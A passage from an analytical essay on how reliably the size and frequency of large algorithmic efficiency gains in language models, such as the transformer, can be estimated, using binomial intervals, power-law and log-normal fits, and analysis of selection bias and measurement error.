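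The choice of trend matters even more for the transformer's 352× gain. At a halving time of 7.5 months, that gain equals 5.3 years of progress. But the other innovations in Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360-fold total contributed only about 9.5× between 2012 and 2023, or one doubling every 41 months. At that pace, matching the transformer's gain would have taken about 29 years.

Compute-optimal scaling passes this test more easily. If efficiency doubles every 7.5 months, even a 3.7× gain is only about 14 months of progress. The strongest evidence that it is an outlier is its distance of 2.5 standard deviations in the narrower comparison, but that distance falls to 1.0 when the two larger estimates are included.

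### Punctuated progress or a steady trend

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress looks more punctuated than a smooth exponential trend, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. The gains measured at small scale support part of this conclusion. The step to the Retro transformer accounts for about 41% of the doublings in their small-scale total of 76×, and no ablation shows a gain nearly as large. The contrast is starker at 2023 budgets, where the share is 72%, but that figure is extrapolated.

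The claim about timing, that long quiet periods separate rare jumps, has less support. Showing this pattern would require several jumps, and their data contain only one change of architecture. They also didn't test the innovations that went into the LSTM.

Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up in their cutoff-year test, which they describe as under-powered. They say their method can't reliably estimate the importance of specific innovations, and that experiments are better suited to this. The transformer's effect, a 5.4% reduction, is about 0.17 at a loss of 3.2, which is smaller than the typical prediction error of 0.22 for a single model.

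Both studies could be right, because a sudden discovery can have gradual effects. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example in which capability $C$ depends on algorithm quality $A$ and training compute $T$:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Suppose $A$ and $T$ are both 10 when a discovery raises $A$ to 1,000. Capability stays at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithm. If compute then quadruples every year, capability rises to 1,600 after one year and 25,600 after two. Without the discovery, it would have risen to 400 and 1,600. The discovery raises the growth rate of capability without causing a jump.

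The transformer's effect was less delayed than this, since the architecture already gave a six- to eightfold gain in small experiments. But developers adopted it over several years, and its advantage probably grew with their budgets. This evidence suggests that the transformer was an unusually large innovation whose effects on the trend were spread over time. It doesn't establish that such innovations arrive in a punctuated pattern.

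The speedrun, by contrast, shows progress within a mature design. According to METR, changes it classifies as shallow or moderate contributed about 21× of the 31-fold total, or 89% of the progress measured in doublings. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that nearly all records in a companion contest with larger models were also modest improvements, and takes this as support for the view that a few great algorithms drive efficiency. The inference is weak, because the contest could not have included a change as large as the one from LSTMs to transformers.

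### One jump in eleven years

If the transformer was the only large jump between 2012 and 2023, the simplest estimate of the yearly probability of such a jump is one in eleven, or 9%. The exact 95% binomial interval is 0.2% to 41%.

The lower end is the probability at which eleven years would contain at least one jump only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the probability at which they would contain no more than one jump 2.5% of the time:

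$$1-(1-p_{\text{low}})^{11}=0.025$$

$$(1-p_{\text{high}})^{11}+11\,p_{\text{high}}(1-p_{\text{high}})^{10}=0.025$$

At the lower end, the average wait for a jump would be more than 400 years, and the chance of at least one in the next ten years would be 2%. At the upper end, the average wait would be about two and a half years, and the chance would be more than 99%.

The interval also depends on which innovations count as jumps.

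| Jumps in eleven years | 95% interval for the yearly probability |
|---|---|
| None (9.6× counts as ordinary) | 0% to 28% |
| One (the transformer) | 0.2% to 41% |
| Two (compute-optimal scaling counts as well) | 2.3% to 52% |

The intervals overlap so much that we can learn little from the count. Even these ranges hold only if the eleven years were chosen without regard to what happened in them. If people ask about this period only because it contains the transformer, the lower end of the second interval falls to zero, because a period chosen for containing a jump will contain one however rare jumps are.

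The calculation also assumes that a jump is equally likely every year, which Forethought gives a reason to doubt. If larger budgets make new kinds of algorithms useful, the pool of possible improvements changes, and it may come to contain more or fewer large gains. Even with a constant probability, narrowing the interval to about a factor of two in each direction would take around ten jumps, or more than a century of data at one jump every eleven years.

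### Estimating the steepness of the tail

The frequency of jumps says nothing about their size. For that, one needs the shape of the tail. If gains above some threshold $x_{\min}$ follow a power law, the chance that such a gain exceeds $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-a}$$

A smaller $a$ means a heavier tail. The standard estimate, known as the Hill estimator, uses the $k$ gains above the threshold:

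$$\hat{a} = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln(x_i/x_{\min})}$$

The standard error of the estimate $\hat{a}$ is about $\hat{a}/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of large gains. With five large gains, that is 45% of the estimate. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, recommend at least about 50 observations for a reliable estimate. With 50, the error would fall to 14%.

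The next table shows the estimator applied to the five largest gains in the comparison, with the sixth largest (about 1.7×) as the threshold. The last two columns give the chance that a gain above this threshold exceeds 100×.

| Estimates for the transformer and compute-optimal scaling | $\hat{a}$ | 95% interval | Chance of more than 100× | Range of that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6× and 1.6× | 1.9 | 0.6 to 3.9 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 8 million to 8% |
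| 352× and 3.7× | 0.7 | 0.2 to 1.5 | 5% | 1 in 400 to 39% |

The ranges are very wide even though they assume that the power law is correct and the gains are exact. In the second row, the transformer alone contributes about three quarters of the sum in the denominator, so the estimate of the general tail mostly reflects one extrapolated number.

The threshold, which should mark where the power law begins, is also hard to estimate. Setting it too low mixes in gains that follow some other distribution. In tests with artificial data designed to make the threshold difficult to find, Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 observations above its true value to locate it well, while the list of language-model innovations has eleven entries in total.

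### Log-normal or power law

Gains could follow a log-normal distribution instead of a power law, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. This would be natural if each gain were the product of many small independent factors. A log-normal distribution has a lighter tail than a power law, so very large gains are much rarer.

Power-law and log-normal distributions are hard to tell apart over a limited range. On log-log axes, the density of a power law is a straight line and that of a log-normal is a parabola. A short piece of a wide parabola is almost straight, and a handful of scattered points isn't enough to detect the slight curve.

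This matters little for ordinary innovations but a lot for rare ones, as the eleven gains show. The next table shows both distributions fitted to those gains, using 9.6× for the transformer and 1.6× for compute-optimal scaling. The log-normal fit assumes that half of all ideas help, half do harm, and researchers report only the helpful ones.

| Gain larger than | Log-normal | Power law |
|---|---|---|
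| 2× | 42% | 33% |
| 4× | 11% | 11% |
| 9.6× | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| 100× | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 1,700 |

The observed gains are only 1.7 times as probable under the power law as under the log-normal, which is no real evidence for either. Yet the probabilities of a gain above 100× under the two distributions differ by a factor of about 7,000.

With 352× and 3.7× instead, the ratio rises to about 40 in favour of the power law, but this result depends almost entirely on the 352×. A log-normal in which the typical idea considerably reduces efficiency would also remove most of the power law's advantage, because its far upper tail closely resembles a power law.

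Clauset and colleagues found the same difficulty with much larger samples. They examined 24 data sets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws, including city populations, wars and earthquakes. They could rule out a log-normal distribution in only one, which had about 6,800 observations in the tail. The 70 tail observations for the severity of wars were compatible with both a power law and a log-normal. They couldn't confidently exclude even a thin-tailed exponential distribution for electrical blackouts, which had 59 tail observations. They warn that distributions that fit the observed data equally well can differ enormously when extrapolated into the far tail.

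### Innovations missing from the list

The list of innovations isn't a random sample, because most published comparisons, like the speedrun's history, contain only ideas that worked. Researchers seldom report a change that made a model slightly worse. Without the failures, nobody can tell what share of attempts produces a large gain.

Small successes are missing as well. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants had published many of their recent improvements only in the contest's code. The commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* who listed methods missing from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments counts more than 40 innovations in the field, six of which the team tested. Even if many of the others fall outside the period the paper covers, the six aren't a representative sample of possible gains.

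Leaving out small gains raises the median and makes large innovations seem more common. It doesn't necessarily bias the estimated steepness of the tail, because the Hill estimator uses only gains above the threshold. That estimate is biased if famous innovations are measured more often than obscure ones. Suppose the true value of $a$ is 1.9 for gains above 1.67×, and researchers measure every gain above 4× but only a third of those between 1.67× and 4×. Gains above 4× would make up 41% of the measured gains above 1.67×, instead of 19%, and $a$ would seem to be about 1.0. The apparent chance of a gain exceeding 100× would be about 40 times the true chance.

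Gundlach acknowledges a selection effect of this kind in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. The paper examined historically important changes, which tend to be those that still work at large scale. The speedrun also includes tricks that work only at one scale, such as particular learning-rate adjustments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests the bias may start earlier. Developers may have looked for algorithms that favour large budgets because they expected their budgets to grow.

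Secret innovations could make the tail look heavier or lighter than it is. Mertens and colleagues conclude that part of the difference in compute efficiency between developers, which is up to 61-fold, is proprietary. A 61-fold lead could come from one hidden breakthrough or from nine innovations of average size. It could also partly reflect better data, so it can't be added to the list as another large gain.

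### How measurement error widens the tail

Errors in individual gains make the distribution look wider than it is. If the errors are independent of the true gains, the variances add on the logarithmic scale:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{observed}} = \sigma^2_{\text{true}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}$$

The errors can be as large as the gains. The estimates for rotary encoding that Gundlach and colleagues cite run from 1.1× to 1.7×, a spread of 0.63 doublings, about as much as the average smaller innovation contributes. For Muon, the speedrun record gives 1.26×, while the commenter who counted more than 40 innovations puts it at about 2×. Some of this variation is real, because the experiments used different models and settings. But in a list with one number per innovation, all of it appears as variation between innovations.

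Errors can create an apparent outlier even without any true variation. The regression's 90% interval for the transformer, 4.3× to 34.5×, corresponds to a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. If 50 innovations all had a true gain of exactly 1.5× and each gain were estimated with that standard error, the largest estimate would typically be about 6×.

Combining direct measurements with long extrapolations can also produce a heavy tail of errors, whatever the true gains look like. Suppose that nine estimates in ten have a standard error of 0.3 doublings, and that the tenth relies on extrapolation and has a standard error of 2 doublings. An overestimate of 16× or more would then occur about once in 440 estimates, compared with about once in 250 million if all the errors came from a single normal distribution with the same overall variance. The 352× estimate is a long extrapolation and is very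 sensitive to the fitted scaling exponents.

Errors don't explain away the transformer's lead, though, because several kinds of evidence show a substantial gain. The controlled experiment gives 6× to 8× at small scale, the regression gives 8× to 10×, and the comparison with the best recurrent translation system gives 9×. Sanderson and colleagues' estimate of 20× to 50× also comes from translation, but its upper figure compares the transformer with an ensemble, which combines several trained models and so takes more compute than one. A gain of at least about 5× over earlier designs seems fairly secure, but there is no comparable check on the 352× figure.

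### How many gains would be enough

Clauset and colleagues' test couldn't reject a power law for samples of 100 or fewer artificial observations, even when the data came from a log-normal or exponential distribution. A likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level would need roughly 120 to 180 gains for a 50% chance of correctly choosing between the log-normal and power law fitted to the eleven gains above, and about 240 to 370 for an 80% chance. These numbers assume exact measurements at a single compute level and no selection, so a real study would need more gains.

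Measuring all of the 40 or so innovations that the commenter mentions would still give too few data to estimate the probability of very large gains. The speedrun has 77 records, but its rules exclude the kind of change that might belong to the far tail. Researchers could learn more from existing innovations, including failures and minor changes, by measuring each one at several compute budgets. That would reduce measurement error and selection bias, and would show which gains grow with scale. It would not add cases as large as the gain attributed to the transformer, and the estimate depends mainly on those.
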